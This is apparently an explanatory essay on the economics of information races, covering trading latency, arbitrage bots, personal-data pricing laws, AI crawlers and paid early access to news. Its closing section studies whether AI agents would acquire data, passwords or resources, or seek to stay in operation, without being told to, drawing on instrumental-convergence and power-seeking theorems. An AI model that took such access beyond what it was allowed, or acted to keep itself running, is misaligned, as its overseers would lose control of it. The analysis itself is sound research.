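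Daily race profits rose and fell closely with trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues use this relationship to estimate that latency arbitrage was worth about £60 million a year in British shares and about $5 billion in shares worldwide. Under different definitions of a race, the worldwide figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, their main estimate is $7 billion. These figures rest on the assumption that other exchanges resemble London's, and they exclude currencies, government bonds and futures, where firms also race.

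The $5 billion is the size of the prize before subtracting the costs of competing for it. If the firms spent $1 billion on speed, they would keep $4 billion, and if they spent all $5 billion, they would keep nothing. The exchange's messages could look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them how much of the prize the race wasted.

The shares of races won in London give a hint about how much firms spend on speed. The three leading firms won 21%, 18% and 15% of races, and the next three won about 9% each. Rivals in a speed contest spend most when they are closely matched, and no single firm was far ahead. But these shares don't measure spending. To find the resources used up, a regulator would need the firms' accounts, including wages, computers and communication links. As with data subscriptions, only part of what firms pay an exchange for a place near its computers is a resource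 cost. The regulator would also have to subtract what the firms would spend on trading even without the races.

### Does fast trading improve prices?

Defenders of fast trading point out that electronic markets are much cheaper to use than the old trading floors. Budish, Aquilina and their respective co-authors accept this. Budish and colleagues argue that spreads are wider than they need to be, but don't think they have widened since fast trading began. According to Aquilina and colleagues, most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before traders were racing over millionths of a second.

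The stronger objection is that fast traders make prices more accurate. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) reviews some of the evidence. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found in 2014 that fast traders tend to buy before lasting price rises, sell before lasting falls, and trade against temporary pricing errors. In 2013, Carrion linked fast trading to prices that reflect market-wide news sooner. Fast traders may also be more willing to post quotes, which helps buyers and sellers who arrive at different times.

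These findings are a good reason not to ban fast trading, but they are less useful for judging the races, because a successful sniper also trades in the direction of a lasting price change. The firm that bought at $10.02 just before the price rose to $10.10 would count as improving the price in such a study, even though the dealer was about to raise its own price. By Hirshleifer's test, the race is useful only if somebody makes a better decision because the price moved a few microseconds sooner, which these studies don't test.

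The same firm can do both useful and wasteful things. The six leading London firms sniped other dealers' quotes but also supplied many quotes themselves. If a rule made all their trading less profitable, investors could lose more from having fewer quotes than they gained from the end of sniping.

### Bots that pay to fail

A blockchain is a shared public record of transactions, so anyone can study the losers of a race without asking a regulator for help. Many blockchains run programs that exchange one digital token for another. When two of these programs offer different prices for the same token, a trading bot can buy from one and sell to the other in a single transaction.

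A bot usually makes the transaction conditional on a profit. If a rival has already taken the opportunity, the program cancels everything the transaction has done so far, which is called reverting. The bot gets its tokens back but still pays a fee for the computing, and the failed attempt stays on the public record.

The fee limits how often a bot will try. Suppose an opportunity is worth $5 and each attempt has a 2% chance of capturing it. An attempt is worth 10 cents on average, so it makes sense at a fee of 1 cent but not at 50 cents. *First-Spammed, First-Served* (Gogol, Schneider and Tessone, 2025) studies what happened after such a fall in fees on rollups, which are networks that process transactions more cheaply than the Ethereum blockchain and then record the results on it. Before an upgrade in March 2024, a rollup transaction often cost between 50 cents and a dollar. Afterwards the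 average cost fell below a cent.

The share of transactions that reverted rose from about 5% to between 10% and 20% on the rollups, while on Ethereum it stayed near 1%. On most of the rollups, more than 80% of the reverted transactions were attempts to swap tokens. The timing of the rise and the high share of swaps suggest that low fees encouraged bots to make more speculative attempts, though growth in trading on these networks may also have contributed.

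Gogol and colleagues found that many bots sent the same transaction several times rather than paying extra for priority. On Arbitrum and Optimism, two of the rollups, more than half of reverted transactions offered no extra payment. Some rollups settle the order of transactions so quickly that a higher bid can arrive too late to matter, and sending copies may then be a better use of the money.

### Failures that look like successes

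Counting reverted transactions misses most of the failures. A bot can send a transaction that reads the prices in many markets and stops if it finds nothing worth doing. The network records this as a success because the program did what its owner wanted. Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, call these transactions probes. They compare a bot that sends probes to a reseller who keeps checking whether a bookshop has a particular first edition, while a rival waits for the shop to update its website. Both hope to sell the book to a collector at a profit.

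Wu and Öz studied Base, a large rollup, from June 2025 to February 2026. Arbitrage bots there completed 21.4 million profitable trades and made 985.6 million failed attempts, or 46 failures for each success. Only 35.7 million of the failures were reverts, so counting reverts alone would give fewer than two failures for each success.

| How the bot searches | Successful trades | Failed attempts | Failures per success | Average fees per success (ETH) |
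|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses its trades before sending a transaction | 7.67 million | 23.63 million | 3 | 0.000095 |
| Rechecks only the markets it then trades in | 8.83 million | 27.63 million | 3 | 0.000045 |
| Searches many markets during the transaction | 4.87 million | 934.30 million | 192 | 0.000253 |

ETH is Ethereum's currency, and the last column includes the fees for failed attempts. The bots that searched many markets made 23% of the successful trades but 95% of the failed attempts. Multiplying their average fees by their number of successful trades suggests that they paid about half of these arbitrage bots' total fees. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the averages give each successful trade equal weight.

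Fees are partly a transfer to whoever runs the network, so computing is a better guide to waste than fees are. These bots used 20% of all the computing on Base. Some of that produced their successful trades, which help bring prices in different markets into line. The rest did little harm beyond using electricity and wearing down machines if Base had capacity to spare. Otherwise, the failed attempts also delayed other users or raised their fees.

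The count of failures is probably too low, because Wu and Öz looked for failed attempts only by bots that had completed at least one profitable trade. They also inferred how each bot searched from a sample of up to 50 of its successful trades a week, and assumed that it searched the same way when it failed.

### When the number of contestants misleads

In July 2025, Base began settling the order of transactions every 200 milliseconds, instead of once per two-second block. The earliest slots had little room, which put bots with long, complicated searches at a disadvantage. Wu and Öz found that the number of bots that searched many markets during a transaction fell from 782 in the four weeks before the change to 157 in four weeks after it. Some of that fall had begun before the change, as a craze for tokens linked to AI agents faded.

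The number of bots fell sharply, but their failed attempts rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million. The remaining bots tried far more often, and average failures per bot rose from about 72,000 a week to 315,000. A platform that counted only active agents would have wrongly concluded that wasteful activity had fallen sharply.

New prizes can also bring contestants back quickly. In September 2025, two new tokens created many price differences that nobody had yet learned to predict. Of the 504 bots of the same type active on Base over four weeks, 464 appeared only during those weeks. These short-lived bots made 72% of the group's 147 million failed attempts. A short measurement would have missed them if taken before the launch, or overstated the usual amount of waste if taken during it.

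Higher fees had a different effect from faster ordering. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Base introduced a minimum fee and raised it in steps to 25 times its initial level. Bots that searched many markets fell from 22.0% to 8.4% of active arbitrage bots. Those that needed many attempts to capture small trades were the most likely to leave, while some that made just as many attempts stayed because their trades were large. Trading conditions also changed during these months, so the fee may not explain the whole fall. But the exits fit the idea that bots compare the value of a successful trade with the cost of all the failed attempts it takes to get one.

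### What a platform for AI agents should log

Most shops and data services keep careful records of completed purchases. If ten AI agents rush to buy one underpriced concert ticket, those records show a single sale. To measure the race, the platform would need to keep the following:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every order and cancellation, including those that failed | Identifying losers as well as winners |
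| Every search or price check, even if no order followed | Counting probes |
| When each request arrived, by a single clock, before it joined a queue | Measuring how close the race was |
| When the platform published the news and when it sent each reply | Telling whether agents reacted to the news or to one another |
| The agent's identity and its owner's | Avoiding counting one firm's ten agents as ten rivals |
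| The item, the price offered, the outcome and the item's price shortly afterwards | Valuing the prize |
| The computing each request used and the fee paid for it | Separating resources from transfers |

Measuring a race requires records of failed requests. Aquilina and colleagues say their method could work with clocks elsewhere in an exchange's system, if they are precise enough, but not without the full set of messages. For AI agents, records of searches matter just as much, because an agent can check a price thousands of times without placing an order that could fail. Gogol and colleagues found almost no reverted transactions on the rollup Unichain while it was testing a feature meant to prevent them. We can't tell from that count alone whether bots had stopped making speculative attempts or had switched to probes.

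The time window should depend on how quickly the agents can react. Suppose a ticket platform takes half a second to confirm a sale, and the fastest agent needs two seconds to read the result and place an order. If two orders arrive less than 2.5 seconds apart, the second can't be a response to the outcome of the first. But other news can arrive in 2.5 seconds, so the platform should also check what each agent had seen before it acted. It should measure reaction times again whenever faster agents appear, because with the old window it could mistake a response for a race.

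Storing every search in full might be expensive. Wu and Öz dealt with almost a billion failed attempts by using weekly totals for each bot and examining only a sample of successful transactions in detail. A platform could do the same, but it should also keep a sample of failed requests in full so that it doesn't have to guess how agents behave when they lose.

Even a perfect log covers only what happens on the platform, so it misses what an owner may pay for a better model, a faster connection or a private data feed. The platform could ask a sample of owners for those bills, including owners whose agents rarely win, since their spending is also part of the cost of the race.

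## Judging races for personal data, web data and early access

A stock exchange can record every message it receives, but nobody keeps such a record of most races outside trading. We can still judge these races by asking who gains from the information, who loses, what the information helps people produce and what resources the race uses up. The answers differ considerably between shops that buy personal data to set prices, AI developers that copy the web, and traders who pay to see news early.

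### Personal data and individual prices

A shop pays $10 for each pair of headphones it sells. Three customers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, would pay at most $60, $50 and $45. If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, $45 is the most profitable. All three buy, the shop makes a profit of $105, and the customers gain $20 in total, because Ana would have paid $15 more and Ben $5 more.

The shop then buys browsing histories that reveal the most each customer would pay. It charges $60, $50 and $45 and makes a profit of $125. The extra $20 comes from Ana and Ben, and the shop still sells the same three pairs. Any labour and computing that went into the data is a net loss to society.

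The result changes if Chloe would pay only $20. The shop's best single price is then $50, so Chloe goes without headphones that she values at more than they cost the shop. With the data, the shop can offer her a pair for $20 while charging Ana $60 and Ben $50.

| Before the cost of the data | Shop's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe would pay $45, one price | $105 | $20 | $125 |
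| Chloe would pay $45, individual prices | $125 | $0 | $125 |
| Chloe would pay $20, one price | $80 | $10 | $90 |
| Chloe would pay $20, individual prices | $100 | $0 | $100 |

In the last row, the data create $10 of value because Chloe's purchase goes ahead. But the shop gains $20 from them, because it also takes $10 from Ana. If the data use $15 of resources, the shop's profit rises by $5 and society is $5 worse off. A regulator can find out which half of the table a real market resembles by checking whether more people buy once sellers set individual prices.

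Customers can still gain from trade when a seller knows more about them. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (2015), Bergemann, Brooks and Morris worked out every way a single seller and its customers could share the gains when the seller learns something about how much each customer will pay. The seller can't make less than it would by charging everyone the best single price, customers can't lose by buying, and their combined gains can't exceed the gains from making every worthwhile sale. Every outcome within those limits can be reached by some way of sorting customers into groups.

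When Chloe would pay $20, the customers can gain anything from $0 to $20 within those limits. An example with 30 customers like each of the three shows how they could get the full $20. Someone other than the shop sorts the 90 customers into two groups, and the shop learns only which group each customer belongs to.

| | Would pay $60 | Would pay $50 | Would pay $20 | Shop's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
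| First group | 8 people | 2 people | 30 people | $20 |
| Second group | 22 people | 28 people | nobody | $50 |

The shop would make $400 from the first group at any of the three prices, so it loses nothing by charging $20. All 90 people buy, and the shop makes $2,400, the same as it would make from a single price of $50, while the customers' gain doubles from $300 to $600.

A shop choosing its own data would never choose this sorting, because it does better by knowing every customer's limit. A shopping platform that knew the limits and controlled what sellers see might choose it. Other ways of sorting customers do harm. The worst cuts the total for every three customers from $90 to $80, because it prevents some sales that would have happened at a single price.

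Rival sellers may also hurt themselves by charging customers different prices. In 1988, Thisse and Vives modelled two firms that could set prices according to where customers lived. Each firm wanted to do so whatever the other did, but when both did, both earned less, because each could cut its price for the other's nearest customers without cutting it for its own. Customers gain from the lower prices, but the firms' spending on data produces nothing unless it leads to extra sales or better matches.

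### How one person's data expose another

A shop may not need Ben's browsing history if it has Ana's and knows that the two are alike. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can make personal data too cheap.

Suppose two neighbours each value their privacy at $10, and a data company would gain $6 from knowing everything about either one. If their data were unrelated, neither would sell at a price the company would pay, and society would be better off without the sale. But if each neighbour's data reveal 80% of what there is to know about the other, a neighbour who expects the other to sell has only $2 of privacy left to protect, and will sell for slightly more than that. The company pays about $4 for both sets of data and gains $12 from them. The neighbours lose $20 of privacy, so the three together end up $8 worse off.

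Neither neighbour can prevent this alone, since one who refuses still loses $8 of privacy and gets no payment. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, and that under some conditions closing the data market would make people better off. They propose a go-between that removes whatever one person's data reveal about others before passing the data on.

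The price of a trader's data feed can be higher than the value of the resources it uses, while the price of personal data can leave out most of the cost. But some of the $20 may reflect a fear of being charged more. That part is a transfer to the seller, and it could be counted twice when the effects of personalised pricing are added up.

### Findings and laws on surveillance pricing

Critics call the use of personal data to set individual prices "surveillance pricing". In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, released early findings from a study of companies that supply pricing tools. Sellers could use data such as a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's current chair, has called the report "a rush job", according to the software company ManageEngine. The findings described what sellers could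 do but didn't establish how much more people paid or how many extra sales took place. We would need to know both to judge the waste.

States have gone further. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counts more than 100 state and federal bills in 2026 on using personal data to set prices, and compares the three broad laws that states had enacted by August. A 2025 New York law already required sellers to disclose such pricing. In June 2026 the state's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban it, and the governor has until 31 December to act on the bill, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

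| State | Sellers or goods covered | What the law restricts | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Large food shops and food delivery services | Using personal data to charge someone more for untaxed food | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and food delivery services | Individual prices based on personal data, apart from openly posted discounts and some other exceptions | February 2027 |
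| New Jersey | Groceries, including household goods | Higher or lower prices based on personal data, apart from public discounts and some cost differences | August 2027 |
| New York (bill) | Businesses in general | Individual prices based on personal data | Depends on the governor |

New York's bill would still let a shop change its prices from hour to hour if it didn't use personal data to do so. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) puts the penalties at up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. New York City's council approved its own ban in November, and Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* describes the vote as overwhelming. A California privacy law may already limit the secret use of personal data in pricing, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

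A complete ban works well in the first version of the headphone market, where it saves Ana and Ben $20 and removes the reason to buy the data. In the second version, it leaves Chloe without headphones. Maryland's law is meant to avoid that by restricting only price increases, but a shop could set its ordinary price at $60 and present $50 and $20 as discounts. New Jersey's law makes this harder by requiring the conditions for a discount to be public and to apply uniformly to a broad group. If Chloe is a student, she could still get the headphones through an ordinary student discount, without the shop needing her browsing history.

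Food is a sensible place to start because most people who need milk will buy it at the posted price. Individual prices for groceries therefore probably shift money between shoppers and shops more than they create extra sales. This is less likely for goods that many people go without because of the price.

New Jersey also lets customers sue for three times their losses, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear how courts would calculate those losses. The headphone example shows the difficulty, because Ana pays $60 in both versions, but without the data she would have paid $45 in one and $50 in the other. Her loss depends on how much Chloe would have paid, which Ana cannot know.

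Consent is a weak safeguard when one person's data reveal information about another. Maryland allows a shop to offer prices to a customer who agrees to provide personal data in return. In Acemoglu's example, two neighbours also agree to share their data, and each is worse off because the other agreed.

### When both sides use agents

These laws cover what sellers know about buyers, but a buyer's agent can also study the seller. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models negotiate purchases with each other as buyers and sellers. Some models got significantly better deals than others for the people they represented, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms.

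A lower price for Ben is a loss for the shop, so if both sides upgrade their models, the price may end up where it started while both pay more for computing. But agents can also create value, for example by finding Chloe a seller who will accept $20. A fair test would measure how many more worthwhile sales take place, as well as who gets the better price. This is easier with simulated customers than in a real shop, because the researcher sets each customer's limit and knows which sales should happen.

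### Crawlers that copy the same pages

AI developers collect text and images with crawlers, programs that copy a website's pages and follow their links to find more. The developers and their users benefit, while the website pays to deliver the copies. Unlike a few microseconds' advantage in trading, the collected data can help produce something useful, such as a model that has learned from software manuals and can help people write programs. The waste comes from collecting the same pages repeatedly and from the fight to stop it.

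Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported in July 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes of files in a month. A fault made the crawler download the same files repeatedly, and the bandwidth cost more than $5,000. When Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers, its daily traffic fell from about 800 gigabytes to 200, which saved around $1,500 a month.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used to deliver images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. Bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. Human readers tend to look at the same popular pages, which Wikimedia can keep ready on computers near them. Bots also read pages that hardly anyone else does, and Wikimedia has to fetch those from its main data centres. A count of page views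 would therefore understate what bots cost. The figures include bots other than AI crawlers, so they don't measure AI training alone.

An invented example illustrates how much of this spending is avoidable. A website has a million pages, and each full copy costs the site $50 to deliver and the developer $50 to collect. Ten developers copy everything once a week, so together they and the site spend $52,000 a year. If only 1% of the pages change each week, a shared crawler could get the developers the same pages by collecting everything once for $100 and then collecting the changes for $1 a week. That would cost $151 in the first year, plus the cost of giving each developer a copy.

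Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly publishes a free collection of billions of web pages, and Wikimedia offers copies of its text for download. But a developer who wants very recent pages, or pages that these collections leave out, still has a reason to crawl websites. And because website owners pay part of the cost of crawling, a developer may prefer to copy everything again rather than write software to check what has changed.

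Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore the request. Some site owners therefore use defences that themselves consume resources. Anubis, a free program released in 2025, makes a visitor's computer solve a small mathematical puzzle before it can see a page. One puzzle hardly matters to a person, but a crawler has to solve a great many. In March 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, introduced a tool that leads unwelcome crawlers into a maze of AI-written pages. The crawler's owner uses resources to collect useless pages, and Cloudflare uses resources to supply them. Such defences can be worthwhile if crawler owners give up, but if they disguise their crawlers better instead, both sides use more resources and nobody gets any more data.

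Charging crawlers could work better. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a system in which a website sends a crawler a price, and the crawler can pay or leave. If the price in the example were $50 per copy, the developer would have to take the site's cost into account and would probably stop copying pages that hadn't changed. A higher price could also pay people to write new pages. But it would keep out some developers who could have used existing pages at little cost to anyone, the drawback Arrow saw in charging for knowledge.

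Exclusive licences need to be judged separately. A developer might offer $1 million for a collection of articles that rivals can also buy, and $5 million to be the only one to have it. The training data is the same either way, so the extra $4 million pays only for keeping it from rivals. Their systems are worse as a result, and society loses whatever those systems could have done with the articles.

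### Two seconds' notice of a survey

The University of Michigan regularly surveys American households about the economy, and the results can move share prices. From 2007, the news company Thomson Reuters had the exclusive right to distribute them. It published the results at 9:55 a.m. but sent them to a small group of paying clients two seconds earlier. About a dozen fast trading firms each paid over $6,000 a month for this, according to a newspaper report cited in *Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017). Thomson Reuters ended the early release in July 2013 under pressure from New York's attorney general. The attorney general objected that the practice gave fast traders an "unfair advantage" and distorted the market, according to WatersTechnology's *TR Halts Early Data Release for HFTs*.

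Hu and colleagues studied trading in futures on the S&P 500 share index from 2009 to 2016. While the early release lasted, traders bought and sold an average of 2,855 contracts in the second after the paying clients got the results, compared with 87 a second at a quiet time. After disappointing results, the price fell by about 10 basis points in that second, with 89% of the fall in the first 200 milliseconds. It hardly moved in the next second, and it already reflected the news by the time everyone else got it.

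To see whether the early release caused this, Hu and colleagues looked at a survey of service companies, which everyone received at the same moment. After those results came out, the price kept moving in the same direction for several seconds. Once Thomson Reuters ended the early release of the Michigan survey, the price began to do the same after that survey too. Hu and colleagues conclude that the early release led fast traders to compete away their advantage among themselves, so ordinary investors traded at a fair price afterwards.

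That is good evidence about how fast the price adjusts, but weaker evidence about who lost money. The futures data don't identify the traders, so they can't show how many of those who lost in the first 200 milliseconds were ordinary investors. *Tiered Information Disclosure* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used records of 118 shares that mark which trades came from 26 fast trading firms. It found that firms that traded against other people's quotes in the two seconds made substantial profits, which is consistent with adverse selection for the traders who had posted those quotes.

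Wu and colleagues estimate these profits at up to $2.5 million across American shares. They scaled up the $41,637 profit in their sample to more than 7,000 shares. The 40 largest companies, about a third of those sampled, accounted for more than 97% of that profit. Scaling up this way assumes that a third of all American shares, or roughly 2,400, would be as profitable as those 40. But the estimate leaves out futures, where the firms could have made much more.

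The two studies can both be right, because some traders can lose money in the first fifth of a second even if everyone who trades later gets a better price. Neither study shows that a factory manager or a household made a better decision because the price moved two seconds sooner. The most plausible benefit, which Hu and colleagues measured directly, is that prices settled more quickly after the news, which made it less risky to trade in the next few seconds.

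A dozen clients paying $6,000 a month would bring in $864,000 a year. Most of that is a transfer, and some of it may have helped to pay for the survey. Thomson Reuters gave the university $1 million a year, plus an amount that depended on its revenue. If the survey couldn't have existed without early access, the fees would have paid for knowledge that people use. But the two-second advantage doesn't seem to have been necessary, because the university had earlier supported itself partly through about 150 subscribers who all got the results at the same time, and the survey continued after the early release ended.

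### Fifty milliseconds' notice of a president's posts

On 16 July 2026, Trump Media & Technology Group announced a similar service for posts on its social network, Truth Social. Sophia and Ahmed, in *Trump's Truth Social users will be able to pay for faster access*, reported that it would give banks and trading firms the fastest access to ten influential accounts. One belongs to President Trump, whose posts often move markets. The service, called Truth API, began on 1 August. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that more than ten customers, mostly high-frequency trading firms, had signed up at $60,000 to $100,000 a month.

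The service brought in $1.3 million of the company's $3 million third-quarter revenue, according to *The Only Thing Driving Truth Social's Revenue* (Landymore, 2026). It ran for only two months of that quarter, so this is about what 7 to 11 customers would have paid. Landymore also cites a Reuters report that the customers included the trading firms Susquehanna and Jump and the data company Bloomberg.

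Gibbs (2026), in *Trump ordered to reveal who is paying up to $100k*, reports that the defendants have told the court the advantage is only about 50 milliseconds. A person wouldn't notice that, but it is at least 5,000 times the winner's lead in a typical race on the London Stock Exchange, which was 5 to 10 microseconds.

The company gains from the fees, as does Trump, who has a large financial interest in it through a trust. The fastest subscribers gain from their trades, at the expense of whoever trades with them in those 50 milliseconds and of investors who face wider spreads. Seeing a post 50 milliseconds sooner is useless outside the market, so the information is foreknowledge with almost no social value. The fees are mostly a transfer. The waste is what subscribers spend on computers and staff to read each post and trade before the others do, and there is no published figure for that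 spending.

The fees could reduce this spending if they depended on how much a firm trades, because the firm would then have less to gain from each improvement in speed. A flat fee of $100,000 a month doesn't have this effect, because once a firm has paid it, being faster than the other subscribers is worth as much as before. The fee may keep some firms out of the race, but a few closely matched firms can still spend much of the prize's value competing for it.

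Hu's reassuring results may not apply here. They depend on ordinary investors knowing about the early release and being able to avoid trading during it. Investors could do this when the release came at 9:54:58 on a scheduled day, but they can't know when a president will post. A program also has to work out what a post means, whereas the survey result was a single number. If prices take longer than 50 milliseconds to adjust, subscribers will still be trading at old prices when the public sees the post.

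Another difference is that the University of Michigan couldn't make its survey more surprising to please Thomson Reuters' clients. Someone who both writes the news and profits from selling early access to it has a reason to write posts that move markets. A letter from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) points out that using Truth Social to announce government decisions makes fast access to Trump's account unusually valuable. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that anyone has written a post to move markets.

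The main public objections have been about fairness. The letter warns of a "two-tiered system for access to government information". The Intercept, a news organisation, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation have sued Trump and White House officials. They argue that the service violates the public's and the press's constitutional right to equal access to official information, according to *Court Orders Trump Media to Hand Over Truth Social Records* (Washington, 2026), published on The Intercept's own site. San Francisco has filed a separate suit against the company, according to CBS News' *City of San Francisco files suit against Truth Social*. In a statement carried by Fortune (2026), the company replied that Democratic critics either opposed free markets or didn't understand the difference between public and nonpublic information.

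On 24 November, a federal judge allowed The Intercept and the foundation to seek records from Trump Media on how the service works and which media companies subscribe. This first stage runs until 29 January 2027 and could establish how much faster subscribers get the posts. The order doesn't settle whether the company must name the trading firms, and the service can keep running in the meantime.

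Fortune reported in August that Trump Media has also held talks with developers of large language models and wants to offer the feed for retail trading. If Trump Media sold the same feed to every AI trading agent, no subscriber would be ahead of another, but an agent whose owner stopped paying would fall 50 milliseconds behind the rest.

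## Whether AI agents will seek data and access without being told to

In the races described so far, people chose what information to pay for. Hedge funds subscribed to the car counts, and trading firms signed up for Truth API. An AI agent may make some of these choices itself, by buying a feed, opening a file or using a password without being told to. A theorem about free information gives one reason to expect this.

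### Why free information never hurts a lone decision-maker

Suppose a shopping agent can buy a box of returned phones for $100 and resell it. The box is equally likely to sell for $160 or $20, so the agent would either gain $60 or lose $80. On average it would lose $10, so it doesn't buy the box.

If the agent gets a free inspection report that is right 80% of the time, buying the box after a good report is worth 0.8 × $60 − 0.2 × $80, or $32. After a bad report, buying is worth 0.2 × $60 − 0.8 × $80, a loss of $52, so the agent doesn't buy. Good reports come half the time, so the report is worth $16 on average.

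If the report were right only 55% of the time, buying after a good report would lose $3 on average, so the agent would ignore the report and it would be worthless. Its value could not be negative, because the agent can always do what it would have done without the report.

The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof of this in 1967. If *a* is an action, *u*(*a*) its payoff, *r* the report and E an average, then

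E[ maxₐ E(*u*(*a*) | *r*) ] ≥ maxₐ E(*u*(*a*)).

The left side is the agent's average payoff if it reads the report and then picks the best action. The right side is its average payoff if it picks the best action without reading. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) sets out a proof that the left side is at least as large as the right. If the agent read the report but still took the action that was best without it, its average payoff would equal the right side, because the probabilities after each report average out to the original ones. (In the example, 80% and 20% average out to 50%.) The best action after any particular report is at least as good as that one, so choosing it can't lower the average. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves the same for an agent that already has some information and receives more.

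An earlier theorem by David Blackwell, as stated in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that every decision-maker, whatever their goals, does at least as well with one report as with another exactly when the second is a noisy copy of the first. Suppose a clerk reverses a quarter of the inspector's verdicts at random before passing them on. The clerk's report is right 65% of the time and is worth $5.50 to the agent, compared with $16 for the inspector's. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an equivalent condition, which is that the better report spreads the reader's beliefs further apart. The inspector's report moves the agent's belief from 50% to either 80% or 20%, but the clerk's moves it only to 65% or 35%.

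Many pairs of reports are not related in this way, and which one is better then depends on the goal. The amount of information is not a reliable guide either. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives an example in which changing a decision-maker's signal raises the expected payoff but lowers the amount of information the signal carries. A detailed list of the phones' colours might contain more information than a rough guess at how many work, but the agent would earn more with the guess.

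### When others know what an agent knows

Good's theorem assumes that everyone else behaves as before when an agent gets new information. In a market, others may change their behaviour, and then free information can hurt the agent that has it.

Suppose an agent is selling a sealed box of phones for its owner. The box is equally likely to be worth $50 or $150 to the owner, and in either case it is worth $20 more to a buyer. If neither side has looked inside, they can agree on a price of $110, and each gains $10 on average. Now suppose the seller's agent can look inside for free but cannot prove what it sees.

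| | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| The seller's agent looks secretly | $30 | −$20 | $10 |
| The seller's agent looks, and the buyer knows | $5 | $5 | $10 |

In the second row, the buyer still offers $110. The agent accepts only if the box is worth $50, so half the time it makes $60 and the buyer loses $40. In the third row, the buyer realises that the agent would sell only a bad box at $110 and offers $60 instead. Bad boxes still sell, and each side gains $10, but good boxes don't. The agent would want at least $150 for a good box, and a buyer who paid that for every box would get only $120 of value on average.

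The seller loses $5 because the buyer knows the agent has looked. The agent could promise to ignore what it saw, but the buyer has no reason to believe it. Even a buyer who can't tell whether the agent has looked should assume that it has, since looking secretly is so profitable. Both sides would gain if the agent were locked out of the information and the buyer could verify this. A platform that limits its agents' access may therefore benefit the agents' owners.

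Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a stranger case, in which an agent gives up resources to stay ignorant even though nobody is trading with it. The agent wants only paperclips. Somebody has studied its program and predicted, without error, whether it will later hand over one paperclip. If the prediction was yes, the agent has already received 100. An agent that knows the prediction has no reason to hand over the paperclip, so the prediction was no and it gets nothing. An agent that doesn't know may hand it over, because doing so is a sign that it has received the 100. Such an agent would give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction, and would end up with 9. If it could commit in advance to handing over the one paperclip, it wouldn't need to give up the 90 and would end up with 99.

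Few markets contain perfect predictors, but a firm might run many copies of a rival's agent and learn how it responds to each piece of news.

### The argument that different goals lead to the same purchases

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps the agent achieve its other goals. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that capable AI systems with very different goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). For example, more money, more computing power and better information could help both an agent that sells shoes and an agent that plans bus routes.

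*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns part of the argument into mathematics. Its model divides the world into regions. The agent's actions in each region can use up or produce resources, and it can spend resources from one region in another. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a certain region but could collect resources there without a net loss. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal plan involves taking them.

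Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of a world made of bits, each set to 0 or 1. The agent can destroy a bit to get one unit of energy, and needs one unit to change another bit. Suppose one region has three 0s that the agent wants to change to 1s, and another has three bits that it doesn't care about. Its best plan is to destroy all three bits in the second region and use the energy to change the three in the first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that even if the agent cares a little about the second region, it will still take the resources there if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in that region.

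Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a resource broadly enough to include technology, and presumably a password or a database. But the agent in their model already knows the consequences of everything it might do, so it has nothing to find out. They leave the search for certain kinds of information to future work.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what an agent would do if we didn't know its goal. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and always follows the best plan for its rewards. They define the power of a state *s* as

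power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there at the start, and E averages over the possible goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can settle permanently in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random rewards averages 2/3.

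An agent at a fork can go left to one final state, or right and choose between two. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and going right is best in four of them. Turner and colleagues prove, for a broad class of such forks, that if one side's options include a copy of the other's, at least as many reward assignments favour the side with more options as favour the other.

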